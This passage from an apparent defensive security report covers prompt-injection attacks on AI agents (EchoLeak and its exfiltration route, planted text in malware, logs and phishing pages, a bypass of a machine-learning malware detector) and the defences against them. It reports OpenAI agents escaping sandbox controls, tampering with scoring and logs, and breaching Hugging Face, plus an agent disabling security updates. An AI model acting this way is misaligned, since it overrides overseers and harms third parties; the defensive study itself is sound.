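*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, gives an example of misuse. An agent that installs software updates has broad permission to change files. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which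 someone with few privileges gets a program with many to act for them. The guidance also gives an example of uninstructed action, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

To tell the failures apart, investigators need to see what the agent read, what its users asked for and what it did. If the instruction to change the bank details is in a letter, the failure was a hijacking. If the instruction is in the claims handler's message, it was misuse. If it is in neither, the agent probably acted on its own, though investigators should first check that the log is complete.

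### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. They called the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain how it worked.

Copilot could read the same emails and files as the employee using it. When the employee asked a question, Copilot searched for relevant material and put what it found into the prompt, so an email from a stranger could end up beside confidential company documents. The attacker only had to send an email on a subject somebody would ask about, such as staff leave. The employee did not need to open it, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft had a filter for prompt injection, but the attacker could get past it by wording the instructions as a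 request to the human recipient.

Copilot could not send emails by itself, so the attack needed another way to get the data out. Copilot's answers could include images, which the program displaying the answer fetched automatically from the web address given. The hidden instructions made Copilot write confidential details into an image's address, so the employee's software sent those details out when it requested the image. Microsoft also had two safeguards against this. One removed outside links from answers but missed links written in an alternative format. The other blocked images from unapproved sites, but an approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from other sites on request.

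Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and announced it on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip such links and images from incoming material. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside emails away from Copilot, which make it safer but less useful. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Nobody is known to have used the flaw against a customer.

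Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use, though "weaponising" is a strong word for a demonstration by researchers who then reported the flaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), however, describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

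### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

A system is vulnerable to data theft, whichever model it uses, if it has access to private data, reads text an attacker may have written, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Later cases support his argument. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, which affected a research agent in ChatGPT that could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. OpenAI's servers made the outgoing request, so the user's company might have had no record of it in its own logs. A year after EchoLeak, Copilot had a similar flaw that took one click on a genuine Microsoft link to exploit. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that the attack combined a weakness specific to AI with two ordinary web bugs. Microsoft had blocked one way of sending data out in 2025, but Copilot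 could still read private data and outside text, and it had other ways to send data out.

The insurer can break the combination by removing any one of its parts. An agent that only sorts incoming letters by subject doesn't need customer files. An agent that answers claims handlers' questions needs both the files and the letters, so the insurer should stop it from sending data out by limiting its answers to plain text without links or images and blocking web access and outgoing email.

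This does not work for the public chatbot, because its answers go to whoever is chatting, and an attacker could use them to get private data out. The insurer instead has to limit the private data the chatbot can reach, so that it can open only the file of the customer who has logged in.

The ways an agent can leak data are also easy to overlook. Microsoft (2025) lists images, clickable links, tools that publish or send something, and covert channels. If an outsider can observe whether an agent used a tool, an injected instruction can make the agent use it only when a certain fact about a secret is true, revealing one yes-or-no fact at a time.

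Blocking every channel an agent could use to send data out prevents data theft, but the agent can do harm without leaking any data. For example, a forged letter could cause the insurer's agent to pay a false claim. This kind of harm is possible whenever an agent reads untrusted text and has access to a powerful tool.

### Why filters fail under repetition

Suppose the insurer keeps all three parts and relies on a filter that stops 99% of injected instructions. An attacker who emails 1,000 employees makes 1,000 attempts in a few minutes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

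1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.996%

Better filters help less than one might expect:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the risk from 1,000 attempts down to 1%, the filter may let through only about one attempt in 100,000.

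*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. If attempts are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts at the 8.5% rate, and a 99.3% chance in 1,000 attempts at the 0.5% rate. The success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, so the attackers were not running out of methods that worked.

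Real attempts are not independent, however. The formula overstates the risk from sending the same blocked email 1,000 times, which mostly repeats one failure, and understates the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure. Unlike a stranger, the competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type. But most attacks counted as successes only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no hint of them, and a thief may not need to hide the attack.

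*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks from that competition now work on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But it also reports that every model tested was significantly less resistant when the attacker was more capable. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore no reason to let the agent handle more private data or larger payments.

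Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defences, such as filters, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack cannot work. Requiring the user to press a button before an email program sends a draft is deterministic, because text in an incoming email cannot press the button. Microsoft says it designs its products so that an injection does no harm even when it succeeds. However, a deterministic defence covers only the routes its designers anticipated. The list of approved sites was also a deterministic defence, and EchoLeak got past it.

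### Building limits around the agent

The insurer should start with an inventory that records what each agent can read, who can write to those sources, what the agent can change, and which named person is responsible for it. The inventory should include AI features that suppliers have switched on in existing software. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend regularly comparing such an inventory with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent not on it.

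Each agent needs its own identity. If it borrows a claims handler's account, the log cannot show which of them made a payment, and switching off the agent locks out the claims handler. The insurer should also avoid giving the agent a permanent password. In interim advice on autonomous agents issued in August 2026, the UK's NCSC recommends credentials that expire as soon as practical, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. A separate program can add the credentials to the agent's requests, so that the agent never holds them and cannot reveal them.

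Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs. For the chatbot, that is the logged-in customer's file. When the agent acts for an employee, the system should also check that employee's rights, which would have stopped the claims handler. It should repeat the check at every request, because a permission granted at start-up may be out of date an hour later.

An AI agent can repeat an action many times without stopping, so it needs a limit on the total as well as on each action. Suppose the agent makes 300 honest payments a day, averaging $100, and may pay at most $500 at a time. A hijacker who triggers 1,000 payments overnight could take $500,000. If the insurer also caps the daily total at $40,000, the hijacker could take no more than that, and honest customers will rarely notice the cap.

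Isolation limits what else the agent can reach if something goes wrong. The NCSC advises running agents only in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments with controlled connections, and blocking network access except to approved addresses. EchoLeak shows why the insurer should check what each approved service can be made to fetch or forward. The insurer should also use one agent to read strangers' letters and another to make payments, with a narrow, fixed format for anything passed between them.

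A person should approve actions that can't be undone, such as deleting records or paying a stranger. ASD's ACSC and its partners stress that the system's designers should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself could leave out an important one. The approver should see the actual payment and account number, since the agent's summary may hide an attack.

Approval takes time, and hurried approvers stop checking. If each of the 300 daily payments took four minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 20 hours a day. The insurer could instead review only payments where the customer's bank account has changed in the past month. If there are 15 of those a day, reviewing them takes one hour. It could also hold these payments for a day and notify the customer at the old address, so that a mistaken payment can be cancelled before any money moves.

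The logs should record what the agent read, the user's requests, every use of a tool and the network traffic, and the agent must not be able to change them. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that full logs are large and repetitive. These logs also contain customers' letters, so they need the same protection as the claims database.

Finally, someone on duty must be able to stop the agent at once. Ending its program may not be enough if other programs are still carrying out its requests, so the NCSC also recommends being able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. The insurer should practise stopping the agent, because one that makes a payment every two seconds will make 300 if it takes ten minutes to find out who is allowed to switch it off.

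### Keeping instructions apart from data

These limits reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, is meant to prevent untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Like the repair for SQL injection, it sets the command before the data arrives.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that uses two language models. The first, the planner, receives the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes a short program that lists the steps. The second reads the outside material and extracts whatever the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it. Before each use of a tool, the software checks these labels against the organisation's rules.

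Suppose a claims handler asks the agent to pay a garage's invoice. The planner writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and pays it to the garage. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer database to a stranger, the agent won't send the email, because the program has no such step. The attacker can still influence the data, for example by getting the reader to return the wrong bank account. A rule that account numbers must come from the insurer's own records blocks that.

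CaMeL makes agents less useful because the planner cannot read the data and revise its plan. It cannot plan for a request like "do whatever this letter asks", because the letter determines the steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

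In a separate security test, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, the attacks worked 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, but 1.5% of the time on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the test used a fixed set of attacks, and stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model.

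Other measurements show a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own, looser design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with its data rules switched on, which Peters-Gill and colleagues had left off, and it completed 18 of 48 tasks. Both papers promote a rival design, and the three studies used different models and settings, so their figures do not give a single estimate of the loss, but all three show that it is substantial. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because many of the test tasks require moving data in ways that no strict rule would allow. Asking the user to confirm those steps can recover some of the lost tasks, but it weakens security somewhat.

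Less drastic defences also have drawbacks, which grow as the work becomes more realistic. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on harder tasks that change as the agent works. The best was a model trained to resist prompt injection. It completed about 80% of tasks on an older test but 53.4% on the new one, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.9% to 9.0%.

CaMeL's guarantee also fails when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details through a database agent and asked a third agent to email a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. The first two agents treated an instruction planted in the database as data, so it did no harm there. But the coordinator included it in its request to the third agent, which trusted the whole request and emailed the details to an outsider. When instructions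 and data were sent between agents through separate channels, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by another 3.2 points on average.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks each step only when the agent reaches it. If isolating a computer requires approval, an agent may spend an hour investigating before the software blocks the last step. Their extension checks the whole plan before the agent starts and sends it back for correction if the approval is missing. It can also enforce rules about how a task must end, such as requiring every open incident ticket to be closed eventually.

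All of these designs treat the user's request as trusted, so they do little about misuse. They also don't stop the planner from choosing a bad way to carry out an honest request. But they suit the insurer better than the test scores would indicate, because its chatbot repeats a few kinds of task, and programmers can write and test most of the plans for these tasks in advance.

### The Hugging Face break-in

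The largest known case of AI models taking actions they weren't instructed to take happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. There were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The agents also spent days working together to make the evaluation's scoring program accept cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI had asked them to attack the targets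 in the test, but they attacked the test itself and then another company.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

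Hugging Face's staff had to respond to this as they would to any other break-in, while for OpenAI it was a failure to control its own agents. OpenAI has since tightened network access and isolation in its research systems, centralised its incident response, and increased monitoring, including of the models' written reasoning.

The insurer's chatbot is far less dangerous than the models OpenAI was testing, which were built for difficult technical work and had their safeguards removed (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). But two weaknesses in that incident could occur anywhere. Separate sandboxes did not isolate the agents, because they could all reach something they shared. The victim also could not tell whose agents they were. The NCSC's interim advice, published the following month, encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders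 to identify.

### Official guidance in 2026

The Five Eyes agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May, two months before the break-in. They sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour by the agent, failures that spread between connected parts, and difficulty establishing who or what caused an action. They treat agent security as part of ordinary cybersecurity and suggest first considering whether simplifying or dropping a process would work better than using an agent.

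The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this rules out the insurer's chatbot, which handles medical claims. Yet they also explain in the same document how to arrange approval for high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further. The advice is easier to defend as a starting point, because the agencies concede that gaps in current methods of testing agents make reliable validation "nearly impossible", and an organisation that cannot measure a risk has good reason to keep it small. The NCSC's own summary, republished by New Business, offers a more usable test: an agent is not ready if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

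In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that use such agents. Some go beyond ordinary incident plans: the agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls around them, and to limit communication between agents to intended channels. They also advise developers to verify and strengthen containment after an incident before letting the agents resume work.

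The agencies' definition of a control incident covers only "uninstructed" actions. According to a footnote, an action caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor counts as instructed. EchoLeak would therefore not have been a control incident, even though Copilot did something its owner never wanted. The Hugging Face break-in was one. So was the case of the agent that turned off security updates, because its operator had set the goal but had not told it to use that method. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which no incident occurred but one was reasonably foreseeable or imminent, and recommend setting criteria for recognising incidents and near-misses.

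The definition separates the causes clearly, but a team seldom knows the cause at the start of an incident. When the insurer's staff find the $400 payment, they cannot yet tell whether to look for a forged letter, a dishonest colleague or a fault in the agent's behaviour. They should stop the agent, withdraw its credentials and preserve the logs before classifying the incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May meeting of more than 400 people, covers attacks on AI systems together with misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It lists an update to NIST's general incident response guidelines as future work.

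## Protecting the AI tools that defenders use

The insurer's security team may run its own AI agent to read alerts and close the harmless ones. This triage agent needs the same limits as the customer chatbot, but a successful attack on it does extra harm by hiding whatever else the attacker is doing. The same is true of malware detectors, phishing filters and other defensive tools that use machine learning.

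Attackers produce much of what defenders' AI tools read, so these tools face far more deliberate attempts to fool them than, say, a bookshop's recommendation system. Attackers can often buy the product their victims use and practise on it without alerting anyone. A method that works may then work on every customer. If finding one takes $20,000 of skilled labour, that is a lot to spend on robbing a single insurer, but only $2 per target if 10,000 organisations use the product. A model that checks logins and is trained on the insurer's own records is a less attractive target, because attackers can't buy a copy and a trick that fools it may not work elsewhere.

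### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, researchers in Sydney published a general method for getting known malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial malware detector that BlackBerry then owned. According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the detector measured about 7,000 features of each program file, and a neural network combined them into a score from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless). A second mechanism compared the file with a few dozen known families of programs and could override the score. The researchers guessed that the developers had added this mechanism to correct the network's mistakes.

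Because the scoring software ran on the customer's computer, the researchers could study their own copy and test as many files as they liked. They found that certain features typical of legitimate software had a very large effect on the score. An attacker could easily add these features to a malicious file without changing what the file did. Adding them raised the score of one well-known password-stealing tool from −852 to 999. The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on 340 of a larger set of 384, or 88.5%. The researchers also ran altered files on machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped the files.

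BlackBerry (2019) replied three days later that this was "not a universal bypass" but a way around one component in certain circumstances. It had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the most easily manipulated features. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the company's own tests put the method's success rate at 50%. The difference hardly matters to a victim, because even at 50% an attacker who tries five files has about a 97% chance of getting at least one through.

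In September, the testing company SE Labs tried the researchers' method and some others on the updated product at BlackBerry's request. The detector caught every altered file, according to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). A day later, Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on the home edition and said it could not check the business edition. The repair therefore seems to have worked where BlackBerry had installed it, at least against the attacks SE Labs tried.

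The detector worked well on ordinary malware and had recognised a slightly altered copy of the password-stealing tool, which the researchers said more than half of competing products would miss. Customers therefore could not tell from a high detection rate on ordinary malware how easily someone who had studied the product could defeat it. The CERT Coordination Center expected no easy solution, because the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. It advised developers to keep using signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning, and customers to add a separate check elsewhere, such as on the email server.

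### Malware addressed to AI analysts

Security teams increasingly use language models to read suspicious programs and explain what they do, so a malware author can now include text meant for the model. In June 2025, an anonymous user uploaded such a program to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many security products. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a message in the code instructing any AI reading it to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. When Check Point tried the program on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, neither model followed the message, and both continued their analysis. The program also seemed unfinished, since it displayed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere.

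A year later, a more capable program used a subtler message. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes malware for Apple computers that steals passwords and browser data and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS attributes it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and failed operations, formatted to imitate an AI analysis tool's own prompt. They seem designed to make the session look broken so that the tool abandons its analysis.

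SentinelLABS does not report testing whether the messages work. VirusTotal's scanners still missed the file a month after its upload, but they do not read a file the way a language model does, so this is not evidence that the messages worked. SentinelLABS also mentions malicious code containing a string meant to make Anthropic's Claude Code refuse to analyse the file. Such an attack uses a safeguard against misuse of the model to keep defenders from using it.

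### Planted text in logs, emails and web pages

An attacker can also reach a SOC's language model without writing any malware. When somebody visits the insurer's website, the server logs the page address they requested and any username they typed. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added text to fields like these in artificial logs of attacks. They had GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. The table shows the percentage of 120 malicious logs for which the text misled the model.

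| Planted text and task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Suspicious phrases also removed | Fields marked, and only fixed answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to ignore instructions; labelling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake note from a SOC administrator; labelling | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Fake end of the log, then a verdict; summarising | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Fake end of the log, then a verdict; recommending a response | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

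In the labelling task, direct orders to the model failed, as they did in the 2025 malware. Text that imitated a trusted colleague or the log's own format worked much better. Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers did not solve the problem, because it still read the planted text before choosing one. Misleading summaries would also be hard to catch automatically, because hardly any explicitly called the attack benign when no defence was in place. They left it out or played it down instead. The defences were simple and newer models may well do better, so the results are more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating the risk to a current product.

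A stronger model was also vulnerable when it read web pages. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built 2,000 imitation login pages with planted text, much of it invisible to human visitors, and asked four models whether each was a phishing page. All four had recognised the same pages as phishing without the text. With a simple prompt, the attack succeeded against GPT-5 on 39.9% of pages and against Llama 4 Maverick on 84.7%. These figures count refusals and unreadable answers as successes for the attacker, because either can break an automatic filter. The most effective kind of text described the page as being for education, research or security training.

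They then added a defence that marked the page's content as untrusted, supplied the real web addresses of well-known brands and checked the format of the answer. On imitation phishing pages, the attacks' success rate fell to 0.3% for GPT-5, but only to 61.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. On 25 real phishing pages where the researchers had planted text, GPT-5's rate fell from 52.0% to 8.9%, so the results on imitation pages overstated the defence's effect. The defence had little effect on GPT-5's false positives, but with it Gemma 3, a small model, flagged 25.2% of legitimate websites, up from 6.5%.

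The danger is greater when the model can act. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which attackers sent requests that left misleading entries in the operating data of a group of servers. The AI agents that managed the servers read the entries and compromised their own systems. Cleaning the data before it reached the agents blocked the attacks without hurting the agents' normal work.

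Emails can fool an agent without any hidden instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) examines email agents instructed to check whether a link's domain matched the sender's. These agents caught ordinary phishing well, but an attacker could register one domain and use it for both the link and the sender's address. The share of phishing emails the agents caught then fell by up to half.

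### What real attackers do

The matching address supports a common objection to this field of research, that real attackers have easier methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for it in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would alter a model's score, and many published evasion attacks use gradients to find the most effective changes. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real incident that involved such an attack.

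They also studied a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, it could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages and sent them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small number of the others, they found decades-old evasion techniques. They argue that attackers choose the method that works with the least effort, and that researchers measure this effort badly because they count attempts on the model and leave out people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed the fewest attempts, 320, but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

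The argument has held up fairly well. The Cylance researchers read the product's code and borrowed features from harmless software, and the messages in the 2025 and 2026 malware are plain text. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, still cites the finding that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade such detectors. The AI models that reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026 also mostly used basic means, such as exposed passwords.

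However, this evidence can miss successful attacks. The phishing study examined pages that had made the detector uncertain, so it could not include phishing pages that the detector confidently passed. Incident databases also depend on somebody noticing and reporting the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

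Before scanning an attachment for malware, Gmail used a model called Magika to identify the file type and choose a suitable scanner. Google had published the same model, weights included, so anyone could practise on an exact copy, and using gradients could have been the easiest way to find an attack. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, changed 13 bytes of a malicious file and got Magika to misidentify it 90% of the time, which could send it to the wrong scanner. Working with Gmail's permission, they showed that some of the altered files could pass the whole system. Google has since deployed a more resistant version, which even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes fooled only 20% of the time.

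Keeping a defensive model secret would have made this attack harder, but secrecy may be getting weaker as a defence. Elze (2026) argues in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* that language models are making it much easier to work out how defensive products operate. Planting text is also easy, since it takes a few sentences and no mathematics. Attackers prefer easy methods, which is a reason to expect more planted text. It makes sense for the insurer to test its triage agent against planted text and ordinary tricks before paying for a test that uses gradients.

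### Reviewing a triage agent

The insurer can begin a review by listing everything its triage agent reads and who can write to it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could use a web page, file name, command, email header or ticket comment to make a SOC assistant downgrade an alert, without breaking into the assistant or stealing an analyst's password.

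| Source | What an attacker can write | What the insurer's systems record themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Login records | The username typed and the browser's description of itself | The time, network address and result |
| Email | The subject, the body and most headers | When the mail server received it, and from which address |
| Activity on a laptop | File names and commands, once the attacker can run a program there | Little that is reliable if the attacker controls the laptop |
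| Web pages that the agent looks up | Everything on the attacker's own pages | The address the agent visited |
| Help-desk tickets | Comments, through a stolen staff account or an email that opens a ticket | The account and the time |

The agent's software should also separate the last two columns. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends dividing log data into fields generated by the cloud provider and fields supplied by a user. The software should shorten the user's fields, mark them clearly as data and keep them out of the rules that link events. For the 3 a.m. login, the agent could then treat the country and time as facts and the typed username as a possible message from a thief. This separation reduces the risk, but the log experiment showed that marking text as untrusted does not reliably stop a model from following instructions in it.

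Next, the review should list what the agent can change. Closing one alert hides one event, but if the agent can also write a rule that suppresses similar alerts, one planted sentence could hide an entire attack. A person should approve any such rule and should also check the agent's verdicts before the login model trains on them.

An attacker may also want the agent to overreact, for example by blocking the network address of the company that processes the insurer's payments. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can only propose actions from a short list, such as blocking an address or disabling an account. Ordinary software checks each proposal and writes the actual command, so planted text cannot make the agent run any other kind of command. The agent can still choose the wrong action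 or target, so the insurer also needs a list of addresses and accounts that the agent must never block or disable.

A live trial with 54 alerts showed how this works. In one simulated attack, the agent tried to stop a program but gave the wrong kind of identifier, and the format check would have rejected the command. In another, an intruder was using a legitimate account. The agent should have proposed disabling the account, but four times it proposed blocking the intruder's address instead. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a success for the short list because the action was permitted. But an intruder with a stolen password could reconnect from another address. Limiting what an agent can do prevents some harmful actions, but it doesn't ensure that the agent stops the attack.

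The review must also cover what happens if the agent fails to return a valid verdict. Planted text might make it refuse to answer, produce an unreadable verdict or run out of time. The insurer should send any alert without a valid verdict to a person, and never close it by default. An attacker could then try to overload the analysts by making the agent fail on many alerts. If it failed on 5% of the 10,100 daily alerts in the worked example, analysts would have 505 more to read each day. At five minutes each, that would take 42 hours, more than half of a ten-person team's working day. Grouping these alerts by the address or account they came from would let an analyst deal with many at once.

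Finally, the team should name a detector that would still detect the attack if the agent had closed every alert about it. For the stolen login, this could be a fixed rule in the claims database that alerts the manager on duty when one account opens more than 200 customer files in an hour. The rule counts files and does not read text, so planted instructions cannot affect it. Its alerts must go directly to a person, because the triage agent could close them if they went into the same queue as the others.

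### AI that guards AI

The insurer can also put an AI filter in front of its triage agent to block planted instructions. The filter uses AI to secure AI, and the agent it protects is itself a cyber defence tool. Uber's detector for attacks on its employees' AI agents does a similar job.

Koutidis and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on 200 malicious texts embedded in logs and 1,000 harmless log lines. When asked directly, their language model recognised 25.0% of the malicious texts. Adding a standard filtering toolkit around the same model raised this to 94.5%, and the filter blocked only one harmless line. It also raised the typical processing time from 0.31 seconds to about 14, which is acceptable for triage but too slow for approving logins. When a smaller, faster model decided which texts needed the full check, the system caught only 58% of the malicious ones.

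The 94.5% figure should not reassure the insurer much, because most of the malicious texts came from public collections of jailbreaks, and none were designed to beat this filter. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the filter they target, have defeated most filters of this kind that researchers have tested against them.

The filter and the agent may also fail on the same texts. Suppose the filter misses 5% of planted texts, and the agent would follow 20% of all planted texts without the filter. Then 1% of the texts succeed if the two failures are independent, but 5% succeed if the agent follows every text the filter misses. An attacker who owns a copy of the product can search for a text that beats both and use it against every customer, so the average rate may greatly understate the danger.

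The filter and the agent will probably miss some of the same attacks. In this test, both used the same model, so a phrase that misled one could easily mislead the other. Buying the filter from another company may not help if both products use the same model. Even different models learn from much of the same public text, so a convincing claim that an attack is only a training exercise could fool both. Choosing a different model for the filter is still worthwhile, but the insurer should test how often the two fail together before relying on the filter to stop attacks that would fool the agent.

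A guard is more independent if it works from different information. The insurer could have ordinary software check each verdict against fields the attacker cannot write. If the agent tries to close an alert about an administrator's account logging in from a new country, the software sends the alert to a person, whatever reasons the agent gives. Fixed rules can also catch some planted text. Koutidis and colleagues found that simple rules detected all 50 texts with common disguises, such as look-alike letters and hidden characters, including one the AI filter had missed. But the researchers wrote the rules for these disguises, so the rules would probably miss new ones.

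A filter should alert the SOC when it blocks something. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) describes a system that turns each blocked instruction into a high-priority alert, so that analysts can trace where it came from. Customers have little reason to write instructions to an insurer's triage agent, so text that really does contain one is a strong sign of an attack. If the filter read the 10,100 daily alerts and wrongly blocked 0.1% of them, it would raise about ten false alarms a day.

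AI can also help test defensive tools, for example by writing thousands of planted texts and grading the agent's responses. The test has to use the actual agent, with its current model and instructions. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from the results of earlier studies and compared it with the real model. For labelling tasks with no defence in place, the simulation predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time. They never succeeded against the real model, so a team that trusted the simulation would have spent its time on the wrong attack.

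If one model writes the attacks, acts as the analyst and grades the answers, a weakness in that model can affect all three steps. People should therefore write some of the attacks and read a sample of the answers, especially the summaries, where an omission is easy to miss. The insurer can also simulate a stolen login on a test account, with planted text in the logs, and run the test with the filter on and then off. The second run shows whether the agent, or the rule in the claims database, would still alert someone to the theft if the filter failed.

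## Dividing staff, tools and money between the two problems

An organisation with one security team and one budget has to decide who secures its AI systems and who uses AI for cyber defence. The two jobs have different catalogues of attacks and different measures of success, but they share many skills, so a small team rarely needs to split into two departments.

### Catalogues, research and measures

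| | AI for cyber defence | Securing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | MITRE ATT&CK | MITRE ATLAS |
| Defences and weaknesses | MITRE D3FEND | OWASP's lists for language models and agents |
| Research venues | Security conferences | Security and machine-learning conferences |
| Skills | Networks, operating systems, reading logs, statistics of rare events | Software security, model training, adaptive attacks, privacy |
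| Measures of success | Detection rate, precision, unread alerts, time to contain an attack | Success rate of adaptive attacks, records that testers extract, honest requests blocked |

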